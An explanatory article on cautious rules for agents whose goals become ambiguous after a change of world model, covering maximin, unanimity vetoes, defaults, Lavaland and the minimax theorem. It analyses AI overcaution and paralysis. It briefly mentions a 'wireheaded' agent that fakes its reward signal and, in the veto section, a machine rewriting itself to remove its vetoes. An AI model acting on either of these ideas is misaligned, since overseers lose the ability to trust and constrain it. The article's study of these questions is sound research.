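# What cautious rules for acting on an ambiguous goal give up: paralysis, status-quo bias and lost value

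## What are conservative goal-translation rules, and why would an agent use them?

Conservative goal-translation rules tell an agent how to act when its goal no longer fits its picture of the world. Its designers wrote the goal using one description of the world, but the agent has since found a better one, under which the goal could mean several things. A cautious agent can choose the action with the best worst case across those meanings, act only where they all agree, or ask a person. These rules guard against misreading the goal, but the agent may end up doing nothing, depend heavily on the fallback its designers chose, or pass up actions that would be good under nearly every reading of the goal.

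Most work on the subject comes from AI safety, where the agent is a machine whose designers cannot foresee every model of the world it will use. A world model, or ontology, is the agent's description of what exists and how it changes. A utility function represents the agent's goal by assigning each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Only the differences between these numbers, and the ratios of those differences, are meaningful, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A goal translation is a rule for converting a utility function from an old world model to a new one.

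### A corridor with a fifth square

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early formal treatment of goal translation. De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and must keep a region of space at a fixed temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent's model is replaced with one based on quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clear-cut objects. The new model may not include them at all, and then the agent cannot work out how good any given state is.

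One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. AIXI, a theoretical universal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does this by always maximising a reward signal. De Blanc objects that people who build an agent care about what it does to the outside world, and that a reward signal is only a stand-in for this, one the agent may try to manipulate.

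His own method uses a map φ from the new model to the old. The map assigns each new state the old state it corresponds to, or a probability distribution over several old states. If U is the old utility function, the translated one is U∘φ, which gives each new state the utility of its old counterpart.

The translation then depends on finding a good φ. Both of his models are simple machines with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent's action moves the machine to another state, with known probabilities, and that state produces a sensory signal. A good φ, paired with a second map from old states to new ones, lets either machine simulate the other. To test a pair of maps, the method translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. It adds up the mismatches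 over all actions and sensory signals, in both directions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). A search program then looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total. The comparison uses only the structure of the two models, so the names of the states don't affect it.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. The search, which started from random values, got stuck in several different local optima, and the best of ten runs produced this φ:

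| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent in his example wants to stand at the right end, and the translation preserves that goal, giving new square 5 a utility of 1 and the other squares 0. If the agent instead wanted to stand in the second square, its translated utilities would be the row for old square 2, which gives the new second square 1, the middle square 0.503 and the rest 0.

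The figure of 0.503 of a second square for the middle square can be understood as an average of two readings, weighted about equally. On one reading, the old second square is simply the new second square, and the middle square is worth nothing. On the other, "second square" was a coarse name for a stretch of corridor that includes the middle square, which is then worth 1. But the figure comes from fitting two models to each other, and it contains no information about what the person who wrote the goal meant. An agent that can walk anywhere avoids the problem by standing in new square 2, which scores 1 on both readings. If something blocks that square, the agent has to decide how to value the middle one.

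De Blanc thought the method ad hoc. It covers only one class of models, and the computation becomes intractable for large ones. Later work has looked for concepts that an agent can safely carry from one model to another. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe, and gives conditions under which one can be sure that its internal variables are a function of the other's. The theorems still hold if the conditions are only approximately met. A goal stated in concepts that meet them should survive a change of model, and the cautious rules are for goals that would not.

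In a 2022 interview on the alignment podcast AXRP (transcribed as *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*), Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the term "model splintering" for cases where the concepts behind a goal break down in a new model. Some concepts, he said, have one clear successor. Energy after relativity is not quite the same concept as energy before it, but the new concept clearly descends from the old one. Temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. He also described an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and of unsmiling people marked "sad". It makes no difference whether the reward was for the face or the word while the two always match, but it matters once the AI can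 edit the text.

An interpretation is a utility function that the original goal could mean in the new world model. The agent may also have a credence in each interpretation, which is the probability that it is the intended one.

### Three rules and a forest

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent looks after a woodland with the goal "preserve the forest". Its old world model represented the forest as a single thing. Its new model distinguishes the number of trees, the survival of native species and the stability of the soil, and the goal could have meant any of them. The agent assigns a credence of 0.60 to tree count, 0.39 to native species and 0.01 to soil stability. It can do nothing, clear dead wood, or plant fast-growing trees.

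| Action | Tree count (0.60) | Native species (0.39) | Soil stability (0.01) | Expected score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear dead wood | 6 | 5 | −1 | 5.54 | −1 |
| Plant fast-growing trees | 10 | −8 | 2 | 2.90 | −8 |

By assumption, a point is worth the same in every column. Each score is relative to doing nothing, and this choice of zero matters a good deal. An action's expected score is the sum of its scores, each weighted by the credence for that column. For clearing dead wood that is 0.60 × 6 + 0.39 × 5 + 0.01 × (−1) = 5.54; for planting it is 6.00 − 3.12 + 0.02 = 2.90. An agent that maximises expected score clears the dead wood.

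Maximin uses only the last column. The agent finds each action's worst score across the interpretations and takes the action whose worst score is highest. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximises minᵢ Uᵢ(a), where U₁, U₂ and so on are the interpretations. The worst scores are 0, −1 and −8, so the agent does nothing, at least if it must pick one of the three actions and cannot mix them. Once the list of interpretations is settled, credences do not affect the choice, so the soil column would count for as much at a credence of 0.90 as it does at 0.01.

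In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the same idea is called reward-robust learning. As *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the agent assumes that the unknown reward function lies in a given set and looks for a policy that does well under the worst reward function in that set.

The agreement restriction needs a default action, usually doing nothing. The agent departs from the default only if the alternative scores at least as well under every interpretation, so a single interpretation can block an action. Clearing dead wood fails because it scores one point below the default on soil, and planting fails because it scores below the default on native species.

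The two rules give the same result with these numbers, but the agreement restriction only filters actions and does not determine how the agent should choose among those that pass. Suppose clearing dead wood had no effect on the soil, so that its scores were 6, 5 and 0. Clearing would pass the filter, and an agent that then chose by expected score would clear the wood. A maximin agent would be indifferent between clearing the wood and doing nothing, because the worst score is 0 either way, even though clearing is better on two interpretations and worse on none. When every interpretation gives the default a score of 0, a maximin choice always passes the filter, because its worst score cannot be below 0.

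When the interpretations conflict, a deferring agent hands the choice to a person or a trusted policy. Here, planting is best for tree count and for soil, but clearing is best for native species, so the agent asks the forester which she meant and acts on her reply. The case for asking is strongest where a mistake cannot be undone. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), trial-and-error learning works only on the assumption that catastrophe (any irreparable harm) is impossible. The paper recommends a designated supervisor for high-stakes applications.

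### Lavaland

Under two of these rules, an agent rejects an action with an expected score of 5.54 because of an interpretation of its goal that is almost certainly unintended. The best-known argument for such rules comes from a 2017 experiment about a robot and lava.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and writes a reward function that works well on them. She doesn't consider that the robot might encounter lava, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

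Armstrong puts changes to a world model on a single continuum, from a car painted a new colour to a change of ontology. Encountering lava changes the model less than learning about quantum mechanics does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, interpreted in the context of the places she had in mind when she wrote it. For each of many candidate rewards, the robot works out how likely Alice would have been to write what she wrote if that candidate were her true goal. The model treats her as a competent but fallible designer, so the probability that she writes a given reward rises exponentially with how well the behaviour it produces on the training map serves her true goal. The training map has no lava. Rewards that penalise lava, ignore it or prize it all lead to the same route there, so the robot cannot tell from what Alice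 wrote which of the three she meant, and it has to keep considering them all.

The robot then plans by maximin. It samples candidate rewards from its updated beliefs and looks for the path whose reward is highest under the worst candidate. The worst candidate can be picked once for the whole path or separately at each step. Picking it at each step is more cautious because the worst candidate can then change along the path. In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was considerably more robust. The researchers thought this was probably because their sampling was approximate, and the whole-path version needs a single sampled reward that assigns low values to every kind of terrain.

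The test bed, Lavaland, is a grid of cells on which the robot moves in four directions. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In two of the four variants, the robot could read the terrain type directly. One of these tested for plain side effects. The other used two sets of sensors that had always agreed in training, but on the test maps one set registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The remaining two variants were harder because the robot saw only 50 noisy numbers per cell and had no lava detector. It received Alice's reward (+1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass) through either a regression on those numbers or a classifier that could identify only the three familiar terrains.

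Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. They published bar charts without exact figures, and reported that their robot did substantially better than one that followed the written reward literally. When the sensors conflicted, the cautious robot went to the target that both sets of sensors indicated. The classifier variant was much harder for every method, partly because a classifier with no category for lava has a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target.

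The experiment shows that an agent can protect itself from a danger its designer forgot, provided it knows which situations she had in mind. It gives little evidence of what the agent loses by being cautious. The researchers counted lava contacts but did not report how much longer the cautious routes were, and in Lavaland the unfamiliar terrain is always bad, so avoiding it is always right. They acknowledge that a robot that plans this way will also avoid good things it has never seen, "like a giant pot of gold". They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions, a form of deference, would be the key to doing better.

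Their appendix also shows how similar maximin is to the agreement restriction. If a robot has two actions and each candidate reward is shifted so that one of them scores zero, a maximin robot will choose that action unless the other scores higher under every candidate. The researchers call this clearly undesirable because zero points are usually arbitrary, so they measure rewards from a reference point instead.

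A robot that has probabilities for the possible rewards could maximize the average reward instead of planning for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue against this because planning for the expected reward amounts to planning with the average reward, which throws away the uncertainty they had computed. This argument for caution is incomplete, because averaging does use the uncertainty, through the probabilities, but doesn't penalize it. A penalty makes sense if the designer distrusts the probabilities, or if no later gain could make up for the possible harm. Both are plausible for lava. The training map gives the robot no information about lava, so its average estimate of lava's reward depends entirely on its starting assumptions.

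The argument is simpler without probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study programs that learn a reward from human demonstrations or comparisons. The data often leave a set of rewards equally plausible, and most existing methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. The resulting loss under the true reward may be very large, and these methods do not estimate it. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. When the task is planning, they measure loss as the shortfall from the best policy under each reward, so their rule is related to maximin but not identical to it. They also compute how large the worst loss remains. If it is too large, no option is safe enough, and the designer must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

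Armstrong also favours caution, in a softer form. When a value could be extended in several ways, he suggests combining the extensions so that each has diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms, and he expects most such mixtures to be acceptable. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a difficult case in which a bank balance should always be high under one interpretation, but under another should be high only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. Past that point the two interpretations are opposed, with no common ground for a compromise. Armstrong conceded that the approach does not really work for strictly opposed values and described conservative combination as a placeholder for a full method. For the bank balance, he answered that an agent should ignore a reversal it has no evidence for. That seems right in this case, but it means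 somebody has to decide which interpretations to consider before any cautious rule can be applied, and how sensibly a maximin agent behaves depends on that choice.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), which infers rewards from an expert's behaviour, gives a small example of the value that caution can give up. The program is given the reward of every tile in a small grid except one, and its single demonstration is consistent with crossing that tile or avoiding it. When the program plans on the average reward, it values the short cut across the unknown tile at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2, so it takes the short cut. When it plans on the average minus two standard deviations, a milder form of pessimism than maximin, the value of the short cut drops to 2.7 and the program goes round. If the tile's true reward equals the program's average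 estimate, the detour loses 2.8 points without avoiding any harm.

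## When can one interpretation stop an agent from acting at all?

In the forest example, an interpretation with a credence of 0.01 prevents the agent from clearing dead wood. Under the agreement restriction, clearing passes on tree count and native species but fails on soil stability by one point. The rule depends only on whether each score is below 0, so a loss of one point counts as much as a loss of a thousand, and the 11 points gained in the other two columns do not count. Planting fails on native species, so the rule blocks every action except the default of doing nothing, and the agent is paralysed.

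The soil-stability interpretation rules out clearing and the native-species interpretation rules out planting, but no interpretation rules out both, so an agent that can mix its actions can still act.

### Mixing two blocked actions

Suppose the agent can choose by lottery, clearing dead wood with probability 0.625 and planting with probability 0.375. It judges the lottery by its expected score under each interpretation.

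| | Tree count | Native species | Soil stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing, × 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.125 | −0.625 |
| Planting, × 0.375 | 3.75 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Lottery | 7.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The lottery beats doing nothing under all three interpretations, so a maximin agent chooses it and the agreement restriction allows it. No other probabilities give a higher worst score, but the margin is small. The score on native species turns negative if the probability of clearing drops below 8/13 (about 0.615), and the score on soil turns negative if it rises above 2/3. Weighted by the agent's credences, the lottery has an expected score of 4.55, compared with 5.54 for clearing alone, so the agent still gives up about a point.

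These scores are averages taken before the draw. After it, the agent will either clear the wood and lose a point on soil, or plant and lose eight on native species. If it applied its rule again then, it would refuse to do either. A forester could avoid this by clearing five-eighths of the woodland and planting the other three-eighths, provided the scores grow in proportion to the area. Proportional scores are plausible for tree count but less so for native species, which may need a large undisturbed stretch.

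### The exact condition

We can work out whether a mixture like this exists by analysing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent picks a row of the table (an action), an imagined opponent picks a column (an interpretation), and the agent receives the score where they meet. Both may randomise, which the opponent does by giving each interpretation a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A maximin agent behaves as if it were playing against this opponent.

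Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets out the theorem that answers the question, which John von Neumann first proved in 1928. According to this minimax theorem, the most the agent can guarantee itself equals the least to which the opponent can hold it. If y is a lottery over actions and w a weighting of the interpretations, then

max over y of minᵢ Σₐ yₐUᵢ(a) = min over w of maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a).

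Doing nothing scores 0 under every interpretation, so the agent can always guarantee 0. By the theorem, a maximin agent is paralyzed, meaning it cannot do better than doing nothing, if and only if some weighting of the interpretations gives every action a weighted score of 0 or less.

Suppose there is a weighting under which every action scores at most 0. Any lottery over the actions then also has a weighted score of at most 0, because its score is an average of theirs. A lottery's worst score across the interpretations cannot exceed its weighted average across them, so its worst score is at most 0 as well. The converse needs the theorem. Suppose no lottery has a worst score above 0. The left side of the equation is then 0, so the right side is too, which means that the opponent has a weighting under which even the best action scores 0.

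The difficult part is the minimax theorem, but von Stengel's favourite proof of it, by Loomis, is short. Let u be the highest payoff the agent can guarantee, and v the lowest payoff to which the opponent can limit the agent. When both play their best strategies, the payoff is at least u and at most v, so u ≤ v. Loomis proves that u = v by induction on the size of the table. The base case, a table with one cell, is trivial.

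In a larger table, if the opponent's best weighting holds every row to exactly v, and the agent's best lottery yields exactly u in every column, then the payoff equals both u and v. Otherwise, some row pays less than v against the opponent's best weighting, or some column pays more than u against the agent's best lottery. In the first case, deleting the row leaves a smaller game, which by induction has a single value. That value cannot exceed u, because the agent has lost an option. If it were below v, the opponent could shift its weighting slightly towards the one that is best in the smaller game. Every remaining row would drop below v, and the deleted row would stay below v if the shift were small enough. This would hold the agent to less than v, contradicting the definition of v. So the smaller game's value equals v, and since it cannot exceed u, u and v are equal. The same argument with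 the players exchanged covers the second case.

The forest does not meet the condition. Even the least favorable weighting, with 0.1875 on native species, 0.8125 on soil and nothing on tree count, gives clearing and planting 0.125 each, which is what the lottery guarantees. But the forest comes close. If planting scored 1.5 on soil instead of 2, weights of 0.16 on native species and 0.84 on soil would give clearing −0.04 and planting −0.02, and no lottery could beat doing nothing. The threshold is a score of 1.6, because the soil scores (−1 for clearing, 1.6 for planting) then equal the species scores (5 and −8) divided by −5, so any mixture that gains on one loses on the other.

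The weights in the condition do not need to resemble the agent's credences. This agent gives soil a credence of only 0.01, and clearing would have an expected score of 5.54 under its credences, but a weighting with 0.84 on soil would be enough to paralyse it.

Two simple cases always meet the condition. In the first, every action scores below 0 on one interpretation, so putting all the weight on that interpretation meets it. In the second, two interpretations U and −U give every action opposite scores, so putting half the weight on each makes every action score 0. An agent that is 99% sure of U then doesn't act, and neither does one that has no idea which of the two is right. With equal credences, an agent that maximises expected score has no reason to act either, so the cautious rule loses nothing by comparison. The loss grows as the evidence for U improves.

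An agent following the agreement restriction is slightly harder to paralyse than one following maximin, because the restriction allows an action that gains on one interpretation and breaks even on the others. The agent is stuck only if the weighting in the condition gives every interpretation some weight. This follows from a theorem by Tucker, which von Stengel also sets out.

Adding interpretations to a list that already paralyses a maximin agent never frees it, because the opponent can give the new interpretations a weight of 0. However, giving the agent more actions may free it.

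### Where opposite interpretations come from

A goal translation allows a pair like U and −U when the evidence doesn't settle which direction the goal points. In de Blanc's corridor example, quite a lot of evidence would have to be missing for this to happen. Suppose the agent wants to be as far right as possible, and the four old squares score −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 from left to right. De Blanc's translation gives the five new squares −1.5, −0.5, roughly 0, 0.5 and 1.5. A mirror-image translation, which matches the old left end with the new right end, gives the same numbers in reverse order, which are the negatives of the originals. An agent in the middle square that had to allow for both translations could not move, because each step would lose on one interpretation what it gained on the other.

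De Blanc's method rules out the mirror image in two ways. The agent's sensors give different signals at the left and right ends, so a mirrored map predicts the wrong signal at both. Even if the ends looked alike, the motor commands would distinguish them, because "step left" leads towards the left end in both models and a mirrored map predicts movement in the opposite direction. De Blanc assumes that sensor signals and motor commands stay the same when the model changes, and leaves new sensors or motors to later work. Both translations would fit equally well only if the corridor's ends were identical and the two motor commands had no known direction.

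Even then, whether the agent is paralysed depends on the goal. De Blanc's own agent scores 1 for the right end and 0 for every other square. In the mirror image, the left end scores 1 instead. From the middle square, walking to either end scores 1 on one interpretation and 0 on the other, so the agreement restriction allows both, and choosing an end by coin toss guarantees an expected score of 0.5. The agent is not paralysed, because on either interpretation, neither end scores worse than the middle square.

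Goals that a machine infers from human behaviour are much less constrained. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function fits it if the planner is chosen to match. If a person has the reward R, a planner that treats −R as theirs treats R produces the same behaviour from the opposite reward. For example, a strong chess player's moves are consistent with wanting to win, but also with wanting to lose and being wrong at every move about how to do so.

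Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation is barely more complicated than the first, because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A preference for simple explanations therefore does little to separate the two. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

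A maximin agent that admitted every reward function consistent with someone's behaviour would have both U and −U on its list, so it would never have a reason to act. Inaction would not make it safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues for an agent with no information about the reward. Whatever policy the agent follows, including inaction, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

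In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) measured the loss from requiring unanimity in a more ordinary setting. Their program turns questions such as "area of Ohio" into database queries. It answers only if every mapping from words to query terms that is consistent with its training examples gives the same query. Otherwise it replies "don't know". As long as the true mapping is among the candidates, every answer is correct. On GeoQuery, a standard test set, the program made no mistakes, even though the data violated some of its assumptions. It recovered 70% of the query terms and 59% of the complete queries.

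When Khani and colleagues widened the set of candidate mappings, their program could answer fewer questions. They first dropped the requirement that a mapping consist of whole numbers, which made the computation faster but let in more candidates. On artificial data, all versions could still answer every question given enough examples. They then allowed for some wrong labels in the training data. In the whole-number version, the program can answer fewer questions as more mistakes are permitted. In the relaxed version, it can answer none if any error is permitted. A mapping that falls strictly within the error limit still fits after a small change in any direction, so for every question there are two candidates that disagree. To avoid this, Khani and colleagues proposed discarding any training example that the others did not confirm, then applying the strict rule to the rest.

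An agent in the forest is less fragile than this program, because the agreement restriction allows any action that scores at least 0 on every interpretation, even if the scores differ. Clearing scores 6 and 5, so it would still be allowed if those scores changed slightly, but a slight change could rule out an action that scored exactly 0 on some interpretation.

### How vetoes multiply

Most lists of interpretations contain no exact opposites, but a long list can block nearly as many actions as a pair of opposites would. An action passes an interpretation if it scores at least as high as the default under that interpretation. If an action passes each of n interpretations with probability 0.9, independently, then it passes all of them with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.35 for 10 interpretations, 0.12 for 20 and 0.005 for 50.

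An agent that has one action blocked can still try others. If approvals are also independent across actions, the chance that at least one of ten candidate actions passes is 0.73 with 20 interpretations, but only 0.05 with 50. With 50 interpretations, the agent would need about 135 candidates to have an even chance of finding one that passes. The true number would probably be higher, because most of the candidates an agent comes up with are variations on one another.

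Assuming that interpretations are independent distorts the result in the opposite direction. Interpretations of the same goal come from the same words and examples, so they tend to approve and reject the same actions. For example, burning down the woodland would fail on tree count, native species and soil.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula that allows for this, developed for panels of language models that answer the same exam questions. Each question has its own probability p that a model gets it right, which comes from a beta distribution with mean a. The more this probability varies between questions, the higher the correlation ρ between the errors of any two models. Liu uses the formula to find the chance that every model is wrong. With approvals in place of errors, the chance that all n interpretations approve an action is the product, over j from 0 to n − 1, of (ak +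 j)/(k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1. These are the results for a = 0.9:

| Interpretations | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

With 50 interpretations, a correlation of only 0.1 makes unanimous approval more than thirty times as likely as it would be with no correlation. Whether one interpretation stops the agent therefore depends heavily on the correlation, and nobody seems to know what it would be for real interpretations of a real goal.

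Correlation also makes the extra interpretations less protective, because none of them will block a mistake they all share. In Liu's tests, every model on the panel gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam, but to only 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Vetoes can also be negatively correlated when the interpretations differ so much that they rarely veto the same action. If each of ten interpretations vetoes a different tenth of the available actions, together they block all of them, whereas independent vetoes would leave about a third of them.

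### A robot that goes back to its spot

A designer who wants the list of interpretations to cover every possibility may deliberately make it more varied. In *Immobile AI makes a move*, Armstrong (2021) outlines an experiment in which an agent generates its own candidate reward functions, and suggests that a diversity bonus might make them very different from one another.

The agent in this plan lives in a simulated three-dimensional world. At first it cannot move or turn its head, but it has a laser that can pick up nearby objects. Black cubes drop in front of it from time to time, and it earns a reward for shifting them to the lower right of its field of view, where a second agent collects them. It then gains the ability to walk around but learns nothing more about the reward. Armstrong describes two obvious ways of extending the goal. In the one he calls ultra-conservative, the agent walks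 back to its original position, looks straight ahead and goes on moving cubes with the laser. In the other, "wireheaded" extension, the agent makes a cube drift down and to the right in its field of view, perhaps by turning its head, and so gets the reward signal without doing the job.

Going back to the old spot satisfies both interpretations, because the cubes end up at the bottom right of the view. So the agent is not strictly paralysed. It can work as it did before it could walk, but it cannot use its new mobility to carry cubes across the map or clear a blockage further down the line, even if its designers would have been delighted. This loss is easy to overlook because the agent stays busy.

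Armstrong does not specify how the agent in his plan would identify the intended reward, but he mentions asking the programmers for more information. Rohin Shah commented that the problem resembled Inverse Reward Design, the method behind the Lavaland robot, and that at least one attempt to scale up that method had been difficult. Adam Gleave replied that any method that keeps an explicit distribution over reward functions would have the same advantage here.

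A companion project, *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, treats excessive caution as a temporary stage. The agent would watch people living in simulated worlds and learn from what usually happens which side effects are acceptable. The first version is expected to be "far too conservative". For example, an AI surgeon with superhuman skills might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. If any departure from what is typical counts as a side effect, the agent will avoid improvements along with harms. The next step is to reduce the conservatism while keeping as much of the restraint as possible, but the plan includes no method for doing so.

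### Weakening the veto

A designer can relax the unanimity requirement gradually. An agent that judges a plan by its lowest score can reject it because of a single interpretation, while one that uses the highest score can choose it because of a single interpretation. Using the mean falls between these two rules. In the forest example, the agent does nothing under the minimum, clears dead wood under the plain mean (an average of 3.33, against 1.33 for planting), and plants fast-growing trees under the maximum.

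The agent can also put a weight λ on the minimum and the rest on the mean, in which case clearing beats doing nothing as long as λ is below about 0.77. Somebody has to choose λ, and the table provides no basis for the choice. The same problem affects a monitor that pauses the agent whenever its interpretations conflict by more than some threshold. If the threshold is too low, the agent can hardly do anything, and if it is too high, the monitor misses conflicts that matter.

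A veto is even more paralysing if it applies to every possible outcome instead of the expected score. Almost every action has some remote chance of turning out worse than doing nothing, so an agent that accepts no such chance will refuse almost every action. It could instead count losses more heavily than gains, but someone would again have to choose a number, in this case the weight given to losses.

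On the AI Alignment Forum, michaelcohen described an agent design, worked on with Marcus Hutter, in which a single parameter between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. More pessimism makes the agent more conservative and delays action, because the agent needs more observations first.

When every action fails, the agent could keep its options open while it gathers information and talks to the people affected, instead of freezing. It could also call a human mentor, as some designs do when every action scores zero. One objection to letting the agent choose its own fallback is that designers add vetoes because they do not yet trust its judgement. An untrusted agent that is free to gather information and keep its options open could do more damage than one that stands still. But freezing whenever every option looked bad would serve a person badly, and eventually it would also serve a machine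 with important work to do badly. Such a machine might also have reason to rewrite itself without the vetoes.

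## What counts as doing nothing, and why does the choice matter?

In the forest table, doing nothing scores 0 under every interpretation. The zero of a utility function is arbitrary, so we could add 10 to every soil score. Planting would still be three points better for the soil than clearing and two points better than doing nothing, so the actions would rank the same under the soil interpretation.

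| Action | Tree count | Native species | Soil stability | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Clear dead wood | 6 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Plant fast-growing trees | 10 | −8 | 12 | −8 |

A maximin agent now clears the dead wood. Adding anything over one point to the soil column has this effect. If we instead add 20 to the native-species column, the agent plants fast-growing trees, even though that is the worst of the three actions for native species. It does so because planting then scores at least 2 everywhere, while clearing still scores −1 on soil. Neither change affects the choice of an agent that maximises expected score. Adding 10 to the soil column, for example, raises every action's expected score by 0.1 and leaves their order unchanged.

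Maximin depends on where each column's zero is set because it compares scores across columns. Measuring every score from the default gives the columns a common zero, but it also strongly favors the default. If we set the zero at clearing, doing nothing scores −6, −5 and 1, planting scores 4, −13 and 3, and the agent clears. If we set it at planting, doing nothing scores −10, 8 and −2, clearing scores −4, 13 and −3, and the agent plants. An agent that must pick a single action always picks the one we use as the zero. Allowing lotteries changes this only when the zero is at doing nothing, because no mixture of actions beats clearing or planting under every interpretation.

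The agreement restriction depends only on differences from the default, so adding 10 to a column has no effect on it. The default still determines the outcome. Each of the three actions is better than each of the others on some interpretation, so an agent whose default is to plant will keep planting.

Changing a column's unit matters less. With the default at zero, doubling the soil scores would change the odds in the best lottery, but an agent that could act before would still be able to, because halving the weight on soil in the condition for paralysis cancels the doubling.

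For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the Lavaland robot's rewards from a reference point, and they tried three. The first is the initial state, which makes the robot tend to stay put when the candidates disagree strongly. The second is the average features (such as terrain types) of the route that Alice's written reward produces on the training map. With this reference point, the robot falls back on trips like the ones she had in mind. The third compares each path's reward with the rewards of all the other available paths under the same candidate, which roughly controls for how much reward the map offers.

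The second option did best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant that a familiar type of route was usually available. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. With the second option, the robot's default was ordinary driving over dirt and grass, which is a more useful fallback than standing still. Only an agent with a record of acceptable behaviour can use this kind of default.

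### Staying with the status quo

Economists have studied a close relative of the agreement restriction. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) models a decision maker under what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where probabilities are unknown. She has a set of probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. This leaves many pairs of options unranked. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the decision maker leaves the status quo only for an option she prefers. Replacing the distributions with interpretations gives the agreement restriction, apart from the treatment of ties.

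Without inertia, choices between unranked options would be arbitrary. They could also be circular, with the decision maker paying a little at each step to swap A for B, B for C and C for A. Inertia prevents this, which is a reason to have some default, but not a reason to prefer any particular one. Bewley says that inertia is an extra assumption, which is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it.

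He also finds it hard to say what the status quo is. If someone chose a plan at the start of her life that covered every contingency, she would have no obvious status quo to keep. One of his three answers is to count an alternative as new if she had given its appearance a probability of zero, and to take the status quo to be whatever she planned before it appeared. This suits an agent with a new world model, since the old model may have had no way to describe some of the options it now sees. But the status quo is then the agent's previous plan, which need not be inaction. An agent that had been clearing dead wood every winter would keep clearing it, and one that had been leaving the forest alone would keep doing that, even if both had the same interpretations and the same forest.

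Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, studied an investor who is cautious about unknown probabilities. In their theorem, as Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) restate it in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, an investor whose wealth is certain buys an asset if its price is below its lowest expected value, sells it short (a bet that it will do badly) if the price is above its highest expected value, and otherwise does not trade it.

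Suppose an asset pays 1 if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and an investor puts the probability of the event between 0.3 and 0.6. She buys if the price is below 0.3 and sells short if it is above 0.6. At a price of 0.45, buying has an expected gain between −0.15 and 0.15, and so does selling short. She does neither, because buying would lose money on average if the probability were 0.3, and so would selling short if it were 0.6. An investor with a single probability would stay out only if the price equaled that probability.

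Chateauneuf and Ventura show that an investor can have such an interval without being extremely pessimistic. In their model, it is enough that the weights she gives to an event and its opposite never add up to more than 1, and that an extra unit of money never becomes worth more to her as she gets richer. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) finds a no-trade region for investors who put more weight on the worst case than on the best. Investors who weight the two equally behave like ordinary expected-utility investors.

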